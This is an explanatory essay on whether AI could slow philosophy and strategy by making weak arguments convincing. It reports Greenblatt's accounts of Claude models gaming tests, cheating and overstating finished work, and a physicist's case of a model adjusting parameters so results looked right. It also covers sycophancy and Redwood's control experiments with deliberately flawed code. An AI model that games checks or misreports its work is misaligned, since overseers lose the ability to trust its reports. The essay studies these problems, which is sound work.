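# Could AI slow progress in philosophy and strategy by making weak arguments convincing?

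## What the claim says and how it could be true

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent argument for almost any position within seconds. In some kinds of work, a bad answer does little harm because people soon discover that it is bad, as when a program crashes or a drug fails its trial. Other work has no such check. When a philosopher argues that future people matter as much as living ones, or a strategist argues that governments should slow the development of AI, readers can only judge the reasons given. A field is hard to verify when no proof, experiment or outcome can quickly and easily show whether an answer is right.

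The claim is that AI could slow progress in such fields by making weak arguments convincing. A weak argument is one that does not deserve the confidence with which someone offers it. A sound argument has true premises that support its conclusion or, more loosely, deserves acceptance. Nobody has to intend any deception for the claim to come true. AI companies train their chatbots partly on human feedback, which means adjusting a model towards answers that human raters, or a second model that predicts their ratings, prefer. Raters who can check an answer will mostly prefer correct ones. Raters who cannot check it will prefer what reads as correct, and the training then rewards that. The same process can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Someone who works out a theory of ethics with a chatbot may therefore come away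 with a better-written version of the theory and an assurance that it holds up, whether or not it does. (In the extreme cases that go by the name of delusional spirals, a user grows ever more certain of a false belief over a long exchange.)

The claim has a weaker and a stronger version, and people who discuss it often switch between them. The weaker version is that AI could cause a relative slowdown, in which a field advances but falls further behind fields whose answers people can check. The stronger version is that AI could cause an absolute slowdown, in which the field advances more slowly than it would have without AI. If AI doubled the pace of philosophy and multiplied the pace of mathematics by twenty, philosophy would suffer a relative slowdown but not an absolute one.

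The relative version is much easier to believe, because it would hold if AI helped more in fields where answers can be checked, even if weak arguments persuaded no one. It would still matter if new technology raised hard questions faster than anyone could answer them. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs must lag behind their competence in coding, mathematics and science. The absolute version requires the damage from persuasive errors to exceed the value of everything useful that AI contributes, including the objections it finds and the literature it searches. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has described a tendency in models to make work look successful whether or not it is, which would be relevant to both versions.

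### What makes a field hard to verify

Philosophy and strategy lack what psychologists who study small groups call demonstrability. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986 what it takes for a person with the right answer to show the rest of a group that it is right. The group must agree on a system for reaching answers, such as algebra, and have enough information to solve the problem within that system. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it. Whoever has the solution needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In *Group Cognition*, a review of research on group problem solving, Levine and Smith (2013) put algebra problems near the top of the scale of demonstrability and mock jury decisions and judgments of attitude near the bottom. For tasks at the bottom, a group succeeds just by reaching consensus,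 because no answer is demonstrably correct.

Where the conditions hold, one person can change a group's mind. The Wason selection task, a standard logic puzzle, asks people which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule, and most people choose wrongly. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites an experiment in which about 9% of people working alone answered correctly, against 70% in groups that discussed the puzzle. Two other comparisons found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, studies of group problem solving suggest that the strength of the argument, rather than the speaker's confidence, predicts whether a mistaken majority will change its mind. However, these findings come from problems where the group shares a system for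 proving an answer right or wrong.

*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens when solutions become hard to check but stay just as hard to find. In the study, 296 people online worked on one of two kinds of puzzle. Some looked for a closed route that visits every point on a map once, which anyone can check by tracing it. Others had to choose a move that guaranteed a win in a game called Geography, where two players take turns moving through a network without returning to any point, and the player who reaches a dead end loses. Checking such a move requires working through the opponent's possible replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on.

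Fewer than one in five people solved the hard version of either puzzle. Those who failed were much better at judging solutions to the route puzzle than to Geography. Of the people who had failed to find a route, 88% accepted a correct one when they saw it and 6% accepted a wrong one (the false acceptance rate). Of those who had failed at Geography, 36% accepted the correct move and 55% accepted the wrong one.

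Using these rates, Amir and colleagues simulated groups of different sizes that decide by majority. Larger groups did steadily better on the route puzzle, but on Geography performance rose until groups had twelve members and then fell. Each extra member makes it more likely that somebody has found the answer. But when each member is more likely than not to misjudge what they are shown, adding members also makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The participants did not talk to one another, and Geography has a right answer that a computer could find, so the result applies to philosophy only by analogy. If the analogy holds, AI that produces more good ideas would help a field little unless its members could recognize them.

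Mathematics is at the other end of the scale, and a recent case gives some idea of how its checks deal with arguments written by AI. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, and OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who caught the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either group could have shown the mistake to the other, and it was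 possible to trace which results it invalidated because the papers stated what they depended on.

Even in mathematics, checking was easy largely because of a tool. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have to read the papers to check the rest, and some found they could not follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

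An argument in ethics or AI strategy can be wrong without containing anything as easy to demonstrate as a sign error. Suppose a model writes a long and elegant argument that nobody has a duty to benefit people who do not yet exist. A critic can describe a case in which that conclusion looks monstrous, but the defender can accept what the argument implies about the case or amend a premise. In AI strategy, suppose the argument is that a country makes catastrophe less likely by racing ahead of its rivals. If the country races and no catastrophe follows, the strategist may have been right or the country may have been lucky, and nobody can rerun events to find out which. In both fields, readers can still catch a contradiction, look up a factual premise, or score a forecast about the next two years. These checks remove some weak arguments, but readers must still use their own judgment on the central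 question of whether the reasons support the conclusion.

### How anyone would notice a slowdown

To tell whether philosophy has slowed down, we need a way to measure its progress. David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) proposes collective convergence to the truth, meaning that a growing share of philosophers agree on the correct answers to the field's big questions. Chalmers argues that philosophy does worse than the hard sciences by this measure. A 2009 survey asked philosophers at 99 leading departments thirty questions. Only one view, that the external world is real and sceptics about it are wrong, had more than 80% support, and on 23 of the questions the leading view had less than 60%. By comparison, mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved seven others. None of the problems in Bertrand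 Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to general agreement.

Chalmers traces the difference to method. Proofs and experiments start from premises that nearly everyone in the field accepts and reach surprising conclusions. A philosophical argument for a surprising conclusion nearly always contains a premise that an opponent can easily deny, so arguments lead, in his words, "not to agreement but to sophisticated disagreement". If philosophers are this hard to persuade with good arguments, a chatbot's bad ones should not persuade them much either. This protection is likely to be weakest on the many questions in AI strategy that are only a few years old, because few people have settled views on them, and Chalmers also observes that opinion shifts more where people start out undecided or hold their views weakly.

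His measure also counts only convergence to the truth, since a field that comes to agree on a falsehood has gone backwards. If most philosophers came to consult the same few models, and those models' answers favored the same view of free will, a later survey could show more agreement than any before it. Surveys of opinion are least informative in the situation the claim describes, because they can't show whether philosophers have learned something or have only been persuaded by weak arguments.

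Chalmers himself stresses that philosophy can make progress without converging on the big questions. Philosophers now agree on many smaller points, especially negative ones, such as that knowledge is more than justified true belief. They also better understand how the arguments bear on one another. An absolute slowdown could show up first in this kind of progress, if weak arguments got mixed in with the smaller results that later work draws on.

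### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented and only illustrate how the parts of the claim fit together. Suppose a field receives 100 arguments, of which 20 are sound and 80 are weak. Readers accept 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the weak ones, which is 16 of each, so half of the arguments they accept are sound. Now suppose AI polish raises the acceptance rate for weak arguments from 20% to 50%, and that AI then changes the supply of arguments too.

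| Case | Sound / weak offered | Sound accepted | Weak accepted | Sound share of accepted | Three accepted steps all sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 / 80 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Polish raises false acceptance to 50% | 20 / 80 | 16 | 40 | 29% | 2% |
| AI also triples the sound arguments | 60 / 80 | 48 | 40 | 55% | 16% |
| AI triples the weak ones as well | 60 / 240 | 48 | 120 | 29% | 2% |

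The last column shows how the harm compounds. If a conclusion rests on three accepted arguments, and each is sound or weak independently of the others, the chance that all three are sound is the sound share cubed, which falls from one in eight to about one in forty. A worse filter is therefore more harmful than the sound share alone suggests, to the extent that people in the field build on one another's work. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that professional philosophy seems organised on the assumption that they do, with the big questions broken into small technical ones, yet philosophers have long been sceptical of accepting philosophical conclusions on expert testimony.

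With polish alone, the field still accepts the same 16 sound arguments as before, but it can build on them less safely. If readers notice the problem, become suspicious of everything, and accept half as many arguments, sound and weak alike, the sound share stays at 29% but the field accepts only 8 sound arguments instead of 16. That would be an absolute slowdown on almost any measure.

More good work can make up for worse filtering, as in the third case in the table. Readers were initially four times as likely to accept a sound argument as a weak one, but only 1.6 times as likely after the polish. To bring the sound share of accepted arguments back to 50%, the ratio of sound to weak arguments on offer has to rise by a factor of 2.5, to 50 sound ones for every 80 weak. It is unclear whether AI raises that ratio at all, since it helps careless philosophers write more papers as well as careful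 ones. Polish might also help sound arguments get a fair hearing. If readers accepted 95% of them, the sound share in the second case would rise, but only from 29% to 32%.

Measuring these rates would help greatly in deciding whether the claim is true, and four questions bear on them most directly. Can people tell sound arguments from weak ones without being told afterwards which were which? Does expertise in philosophy or strategy protect readers, or only help them find better reasons for a mistake? How much does sycophancy add to the problem, given that a model may approve a person's weak argument before any critic has seen it? Do reviewers, human or AI, catch what individual readers miss? On the starting figures, a second, independent reader with the same standards would raise the share of accepted arguments that are sound from 50% to 80%. If polish has raised false acceptance to 50%,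 a second reading raises that share only from 29% to 39%, and by less if both readers fall for the same polished arguments.

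## The case that AI will slow philosophy and strategy

Wei Dai has warned for several years that AI could turn out much weaker at philosophy and long-range strategy than at coding, mathematics and science. He has since added that it could set these fields back outright. Ryan Greenblatt came to a related worry by using AI models on difficult research tasks and finding that the results looked better than they were. Their arguments, together with one about what happens when philosophers grade a model's work, fit into six premises:

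1. Training improves a model fastest where developers have huge amounts of data or quick, cheap feedback. Philosophy and long-range strategy offer little of either.
2. Nobody understands metaphilosophy (how philosophy makes progress and how to judge its answers) well enough to build a substitute for that feedback.
3. Developers therefore fall back on human approval, and training for approval makes arguments persuasive faster than it makes them sound.
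4. Readers cannot reliably tell the difference, so they accept more weak arguments than before.
5. Their mistakes last, because no failed experiment exposes them, and later work builds on them.
6. The damage outweighs the good arguments, objections and literature searches that AI also supplies.

If AI speeds up the fields with good feedback, the first two premises are enough for a relative slowdown. The argument for an absolute slowdown also needs the other four, so someone who doubts any of those four can reject it and still expect philosophy to fall behind. Dai says an absolute slowdown may happen but doesn't forecast one. Greenblatt argues mainly for a relative slowdown.

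### Why philosophy might fall behind

When a company trains a model to write code, it can give the model a problem, run its program against tests, and reinforce whatever led to a pass. This is fast and cheap, so the company can repeat it a huge number of times. There are no such tests for writing about personal identity. A model can learn from what philosophers have written, but they disagree with each other, and there is no agreed set of correct answers to train on.

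In strategy, events eventually provide some feedback. AI companies could ask users to report back six months after receiving a strategic memo, when some of its predictions have come true or failed. That would probably improve advice on carrying out concrete tasks, which companies already have commercial reasons to improve. Dai worries more about what he calls grand strategy, the highest-level choices, such as whether to pause AI development. Six months is rarely long enough to judge those choices.

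If philosophers could state exactly what makes an argument in their field good, developers could turn that statement into a test and train models on it, as they can with proof checkers in mathematics. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) describes the aim as understanding metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he estimates that reaching this understanding may take at least several decades, based on comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

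Dai thinks AI probably won't help much with this work either, because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and a model that is weak at philosophy will be weak at metaphilosophy too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the point with Dai in 2019, was not persuaded. He replied that if metaphilosophy is simply too hard for AI, it will be too hard whether or not people work on it beforehand. If the supposed problem is that people neglected it, he saw no reason why a capable AI could not start on it later.

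Shah also pointed out that technology was outpacing philosophy long before AI, so what matters is whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He guessed that the gap might even shrink, because philosophy may have more room for improvement. Humans are only just capable of philosophy, whereas some other animals manage a little technology. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

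The answer also depends on whether one compares progress in philosophy and technology by ratio or by difference. Suppose technology advances ten steps a year and philosophy one, so the gap widens by nine steps a year. If AI triples both rates, the ratio stays the same, but the gap widens by 27 steps a year. Anyone who fears that new technology will raise moral questions faster than people can answer them should worry about the faster-growing gap, even if AI is as good at philosophy as at engineering.

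Dai himself has raised a consideration on the other side. AI might accelerate philosophy and strategy more than science and engineering, which more often have to wait for experiments. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives much the same point as one of its reasons for optimism. This is a good reason to expect more philosophy per year, but its quality would depend on whether someone can tell which arguments to keep.

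Other critics expect models to learn philosophical skill from existing texts and human ratings, as they have learned much else, and expect people to notice if they do not. Nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics, but an AI philosopher could have faults that only a better philosopher would see. The same critics ask why philosophy deserves special attention when an AI could also recommend economic policies that look good and turn out badly. Dai answers that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He is less confident that it could recover from a philosophical mistake made at the wrong moment, for instance if people became able to make their current values permanent and did so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology.

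Training might also weaken philosophical reasoning directly. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that if developers train a model to hold certain values and to treat them as correct, or at least not wrong, the training would suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on those values. Or the model might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, and so reason badly about what values an AI should have. This is a conjecture about how training works, not based on an experiment. If it is right, the harm would be much greater in some parts of ethics than in, say, the philosophy of physics.

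### How a field could go backwards

Dai's stronger worry is about models that are bad at philosophy and good at persuasion. A model that was only bad at philosophy would do little harm, because people would stop using it. One that is also persuasive could harm a field by convincing people of plausible arguments it produces, or by convincing them that their own bad ideas are good.

Dai pictures a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, with objections to each argument, replies to each objection, and so on. The tree grows exponentially. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round would contain 59,049 replies. Nobody knows how much of the tree philosophers have to explore before the answer becomes clear, and they rely on intuition to decide which branches to pursue.

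AI could expand the tree of arguments far faster than people can. If it has poor judgment about which branches matter, it will fill in the wrong ones, and even with good judgment it could produce more literature than anyone can read in time. Dai expects many people to be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions too, especially if new technology keeps raising urgent questions. Others might insist on drawing their own conclusions and get them wrong, even with AI's help.

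Developers might try to build a cautious AI that consults people whenever it is unsure. In the 2019 exchange, Dai objected that the AI's questions could change what people value, leaving it no safe way to ask them. Shah replied that a person who thought of the same question on their own would presumably face the same risk, and that the AI could hold back dangerous questions until it and its overseers understood the danger better. Dai doubted that companies could be that cautious while competing for users. Someone who wants an argument for a favourite theory can go to whichever provider will write one.

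### When philosophers grade the arguments

The most natural way to train an AI to do better philosophy is to train it on ratings from professional philosophers. They know the subject, but even they cannot check the answers, so their ratings would still reward bad arguments that seem good to them. Even an honest model that shared its users' aims could therefore lead people to adopt a badly mistaken ethics.

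An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a score is the sum of an argument's soundness and its appeal, and the two vary independently among the arguments a model might write. Soundness then accounts for V<sub>s</sub> / (V<sub>s</sub> + V<sub>a</sub>) of any gain in score, where V<sub>s</sub> is the variance of soundness and V<sub>a</sub> the variance of appeal. If appeal has twice the standard deviation of soundness, it has four times the variance, so two points of a ten-point gain come from soundness and eight from appeal.

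On these assumptions the arguments do get better. They just seem to have improved five times as much as they really have, so a reader who trusts them as much as equally impressive human work will be overconfident. Average soundness falls only if the two qualities pull against each other. They might, because admitting that a serious objection remains unanswered makes a paper more trustworthy but less impressive. With the same spreads, soundness starts to fall as scores rise once the correlation between the two is more negative than −0.5. Nobody has measured that correlation for philosophy. (Experiments on other tasks have tested whether training on human approval makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate, and a later section covers them.)

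Graders can also reject sound arguments because the conclusions are strange. Philosophers in a society that took slavery for granted might well have marked down an argument for abolishing it. Forethought has discussed how selecting against "weird" moral reasoning could lock in something mediocre, and whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they are. A model trained on such graders' judgements could become very good at defending conventional views, which would slow the field even if everything the model wrote was reasonable.

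One proposed remedy is to train the model against persuading people of falsehoods. Developers would include questions whose answers they can prove, and penalise the model instead of rewarding it whenever a grader approved a provably wrong answer. This might make the model good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for incorrect ones, even on questions where no proof exists. Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others, so training it to be honest in one narrow way might also make it more honest elsewhere.

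The proposer thinks this remedy probably would not work and is unsure whether trying it would raise or lower the risk. Reinforcement learning, which rewards and penalises a model's outputs, is probably not enough to prevent misbehaviour in general, including this kind. A model might only pretend to be unpersuasive when it is wrong, to earn the reward. It could also learn to be careful on questions with provable answers and carry on as before on all others, where it is never penalised. Having AI write formal proofs in moral philosophy would avoid the problem, but only for questions that a proof can settle.

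### Greenblatt's observations

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and declared tasks finished when they plainly were not. He had mostly used them on large or unusual programming and research tasks, often leaving them to work alone for long periods.

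In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous operations and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. The model's summary described the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it replied that it had not.

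Greenblatt saw the same pattern with a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning. The AI had included the answer to an intermediate step in the questions, which defeated their purpose. When he asked to see some of the data, it displayed a neatly formatted sample without comment, but it identified the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues. On another occasion, several copies of a model worked separately on raising a numerical score, and one of them cheated. Greenblatt asked a model to compare and combine their approaches. It did not mention the cheating until he asked, when it did so immediately, and he lost time refining a combination that included the cheat.

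On some very hard tasks that lacked a clean automatic grade, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he does not know how widely that holds. He almost never saw either model volunteer that it might have done a poor job. The models also seemed barely to try on purely conceptual work and writing, which he thinks has partly separate causes. His general impression was that models were improving faster at looking useful than at being useful, and that the difference was greatest where work was hard to check.

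Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking. He attributes it to a jumble of habits that earned good grades in training, and does not think the models had a secret plan or usually set out to deceive him. If a grader cannot tell whether the model skipped a difficult step, the model loses no marks for skipping it without saying so, but may lose many for trying it and visibly failing. A model that learns this on programming tasks may do the same in philosophy, for example by leaving the strongest objection out of an essay or answering a weaker one.

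This is largely one researcher's experience, and Redwood Research did not publish it as a controlled study. Greenblatt says that his use is unusual and probably brings out more of the behaviour than ordinary programming does. He often could not tell whether a model had misrepresented its work or had simply misunderstood the task. But other people have described similar behaviour. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, found while writing a paper with Claude that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match and altered an uncertainty band because the curve did not look smooth. He caught this because he knew what the calculation should involve and checked it.

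Some employees of AI companies accept much of what Greenblatt reports but think it omits some good news. They believe that current models do not strategically undermine their training or oversight, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agrees. Such admissions are a safeguard in programming, where a user can ask whether the model ran the tests. They may be less useful in philosophy, where a model can sincerely say that a weak argument is sound because it, like the user, cannot see the flaw.

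Another reply is that people in large organisations also hide mistakes and exaggerate successes, because those who look competent get promoted. If AI is no worse than they are, it need not make a field's judgment worse, and correcting a model may be easier than reforming an institution. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI will slow progress in absolute terms, because that depends on how AI compares with the people already doing the work. Greenblatt's comparison is harsher, as he would consider a human colleague who behaved like these models "pathologically dishonest", though he accepts that the analogy has limits.

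### Why hard-to-check research might suffer most

Greenblatt is most concerned about safety research, which tries to keep powerful AI under control, and macrostrategy, which studies how humanity should handle AI and the long-term future. When he wrote about this for Redwood Research, he thought apparent-success-seeking reduced AI's usefulness for safety research only a little more than its usefulness for making AI more capable. He expected the difference to grow because companies will first fix the problems that cost them money.

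Much depends on how they fix them. Greenblatt considers several possibilities:

| How companies improve the models | Likely effect on hard-to-check research |
|---|---|
| Better data and grading for tasks that matter to AI development and are fairly easy to check | Little improvement, except in safety work that resembles ordinary AI engineering |
| Extreme skill at raising easily measured scores | None |
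| Better ways of supervising models on tasks where people mostly agree about the answer | Improvement in some areas, but not enough to rely on AI for the rest |
| General methods that make good behaviour carry over from easy tasks to hard ones | Possibly a full solution, as long as the models are not secretly working against their developers |

Only the last would help philosophy or macrostrategy much, and a company could make a lot of money from the others without achieving it. Greenblatt fears an outcome he calls "Slopolis", in which highly capable AI still produces poor work that looks good in areas where experts cannot settle their disagreements. The models might fail to detect that their work was poor. He thinks this is the most likely of the troubling scenarios he describes for around the time when AI takes over AI research.

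His forecasts reflect the same division. For tasks about as hard to check as his own, and similarly near the limit of what the models can do, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to useful work. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can test the result, and checking an answer may be little easier than producing one, a description that fits most of philosophy.

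Early news was consistent with the optimistic half. Anthropic said its next model, Opus 4.7, had improved on many of the behaviours he described. Even if that trend continues, it will not settle the question for philosophy, because improvement is easiest to see on tasks where people can check the work. Dai uses the term "illegible problems" for crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed, a topic he discussed in his interview with Forethought. A model that stopped making visible mistakes but still wrote subtly bad philosophy would be a likely example of such a problem, since people would have less reason to suspect it.

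Greenblatt's argument does not by itself show that AI will slow progress in absolute terms, because a research assistant that is less useful than it seems can still be useful. It does harm only when people act on that false impression, as Greenblatt did when he spent time on the approach that cheated. He found out soon enough to change course. A strategist who built a year's work on a flawed AI-written argument might lose the year, and others might cite the work before anyone found the flaw.

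### A complaint about the purpose of philosophy

The philosopher Dan Kaufman objects to AI on quite different grounds. In August 2026, Brian Leiter's philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, published his attack on colleagues who use AI in their research, in a post titled *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. Kaufman thinks they mistake philosophy for a way of accumulating truths. He doubts that philosophers will ever agree on questions they have disputed for millennia, such as free will and determinism. He sees philosophy as closer to literature, where it matters whose voice and outlook a work expresses. He also asks how software that lacks human feelings and perceptions could help anyone understand beauty, value, obligation and virtue, which all involve them.

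If Kaufman is right, AI will contribute little to philosophy, but philosophers could ignore it and do no worse than before. His complaint therefore supports a relative slowdown at most, and an odd one, since he does not think philosophy was heading towards settled answers. In a reply on Leiter Reports, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero argued, much as Chalmers does, that philosophers still make progress by learning which arguments fail. Much of that work is trying one objection after another, which AI might do very well.

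Kaufman complains that philosophers in large, well-staffed departments have begun to prefer working alone with Claude or ChatGPT to talking with their colleagues. Colleagues who disagree are one of the few checks a philosophical argument gets before publication. If philosophers talk to AI instead, more weak arguments could be published without facing a serious objection, unless the AI raises one.

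## The case that AI will improve reasoning in these fields

Optimists about AI and philosophy mostly accept that nobody can verify the answers. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog starts from this difficulty in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, but still gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger does not predict when, but also makes the more modest claim that AI will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if it never reaches them.

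Even if either claim is true, AI could make philosophy worse for a time, because the field would benefit from a better reasoner only if philosophers could recognise its good judgment. So optimists need to show that AI can reason well about questions whose answers nobody can check, and that people will be able to tell when it has.

### Knowledge that nobody can verify

People know plenty of things they cannot check. Stars that have moved beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist. The universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with signs of age built in. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers have knowledge of this sort too, for instance that logical positivism is false. (Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if logic or observation can settle it.)

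Evolution favoured general intelligence because it helped people survive and reproduce. Philosophical ability was a by-product, since correctly answering Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, did not help anyone have more children. AI might acquire philosophical ability in the same way, by becoming very good at everything else. Developers can also aim for it directly, which evolution never did, so Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to do better than humans in the long run.

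One objection is that humans may have insight into ethics only because moral truths depend on human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this could not explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God. If ethics does depend on what people would value in certain circumstances, it should be easier for AI to study, because some of those facts can be checked. Another objection is that a being that has never felt pain may not be able to see why pain is bad. AI might learn that judgment from human writing, as current models seem to have done, or people could build conscious AI for the purpose.

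The analogy with evolution is weakest where it assumes that developers can aim at philosophical competence. The pessimists argue that developers can only aim at what graders approve of, in which case they may get something other than competence. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that better reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent. An AI that started from the assumption that only pleasure matters could derive a perfectly consistent system of ethics and still be wrong throughout. Bentham's Bulldog is undecided on whether superintelligence would bring philosophical ability.

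In a comment on the Forethought post, a reader argues that people reach conclusions they can't check by extending theories that have passed tests elsewhere, and that pure thought adds little. For example, we believe that distant stars still exist after we lose sight of them because physicists have a well-tested theory that gives no reason to think they vanish. The reader thinks ethics also advances through experience. If so, AI would make progress in philosophy more slowly than optimists expect, because it would still need evidence from the world.

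Bentham's Bulldog has a fallback argument that requires no breakthrough. Current models seem to do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. If they keep improving, they should become somewhat better than the best living philosophers at drawing distinctions and finding objections. But the best living philosophers disagree with one another, and these models probably would too. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that in this scenario humanity would probably still miss most of the value the future could have had.

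### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes improving AIs' reasoning in stages. Philosophers would design tests and grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would modify the AIs to score better. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat above their own level, this should produce AIs that reason better than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after, and so on. Graders at every stage are supposed to reward skill whether or not they agree with the conclusion, unless it is so absurd that the reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere. Developers could also repeat the process with different models and trust the answers those models agree on.

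The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who worked on ethics and personal identity. Many people can see that his work is excellent, though few could match it. But philosophers who admire Parfit often think he was wrong, so their admiration shows only that they can recognise skill. The plan rewards skill, and will lead to true answers only if skilled reasoning does. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it may not, since an ideal follower of Kant might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian.

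Recognizing a good answer is sometimes as hard as finding one. Judging whether a chess move is the best available takes much the same search as finding the best move. Amir and colleagues found a similar problem with the game Geography, and philosophy may be like this too if judging an argument means working through Dai's tree of objections and replies. But much of what people have learned is easier to check than it was to discover, and an argument that nobody could assess without repeating the whole search would be a poor basis for further work anyway.

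Errors could also build up over generations. Suppose each generation of graders has a 95% chance of choosing a real improvement over a change that only looks like one. The chance of ten real improvements in a row is then about 60%. A later generation might notice and undo an earlier mistake, but it would be less likely to do so if its graders had trained it to find that mistake convincing. Agreement between ladders offers some protection, though less if they all begin with the same texts and philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog says the ability to recognise better work might end at some level, but would find it a bit surprising if it ended abruptly.

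### Choosing rules of reasoning by their record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change society, has a plan that relies less on philosophers' taste. He described it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast. It has roughly five steps:

1. Write down rules of good reasoning in plain language and train AIs to follow them. One rule might be to ask whether you would judge the evidence in the same way if it favoured your political opponents.
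2. Find out which rules give the best results on questions with known answers.
3. Prefer a short, simple set, because a long enough list of rules could smuggle in whatever answers its writers wanted.
4. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
5. Apply the surviving rules to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

Shulman's main evidence that rules can do this much comes from science. He estimates that about half the studies in prestigious journals fail to give the same result when other scientists repeat them, often because researchers chose their hypothesis or analysis after seeing the data. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan and promise to publish whatever it finds. Shulman says these studies hold up about as often as their statistics imply they should. The rule made these studies much more reliable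 without dictating their conclusions. But scientists could check that the rule worked by repeating the experiments, and there is no equivalent check for a theory of ethics.

The fourth step has a small precedent in programming. Redwood Research had GPT-4 write code with hidden flaws that an attacker could exploit, then tested procedures for getting useful code out of it without letting the flaws through. The procedures were imperfect but helped. Shulman hopes that a mature version of this work would produce rules under which even a superintelligent AI could succeed only by telling the truth.

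For strategy, he suggests testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. He adds that there can't be many such tests, because world history has happened only once and its large events are connected. Once developers have corrected an AI on quantum mechanics, for example, it has already learned something about whether nuclear weapons exist. By contrast, an AI could practise on the romantic lives of a hundred million people, since most of them have little to do with one another. AI would therefore get little independent practice on the questions in grand strategy that worry Dai most.

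Bentham's Bulldog calls Shulman's plan arguably the most promising and describes a version in which developers build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions". One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might give more to simple general principles. Developers would test which AI does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask that AI about ethics and trust its answers.

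This assumes that what works on questions with answers also works on questions without them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it might not, because science may mostly need simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require starting from the right intuitions. Two constitutions could also forecast equally well and still disagree about whether it is good to create more happy people, in which case their forecasting records would give no reason to prefer either.

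One suggestion in the comments on the post is to give the AI philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. That might rule out an AI that defended slavery. But someone has to decide which answers deserve confidence, and a commenter points out that this brings back the problem of how to judge philosophical methods. The commenter would also ask whether the AI's rules seem reasonable in themselves. This is sensible, but it relies on the kind of human judgment that Shulman's tests were meant to improve on.

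Shulman's case is stronger where moral disputes contain factual mistakes. People who wanted to keep women out of certain professions used to argue that women did not want to enter them, in which case a ban would have been unnecessary. Defenders of absolute monarchy claimed that God had given kings the right to rule. AI that exposed errors like these could improve ethics a good deal without settling what is ultimately valuable. The same is true in AI strategy, where the case for racing ahead of a rival country depends partly on what the rival can do and how it would react.

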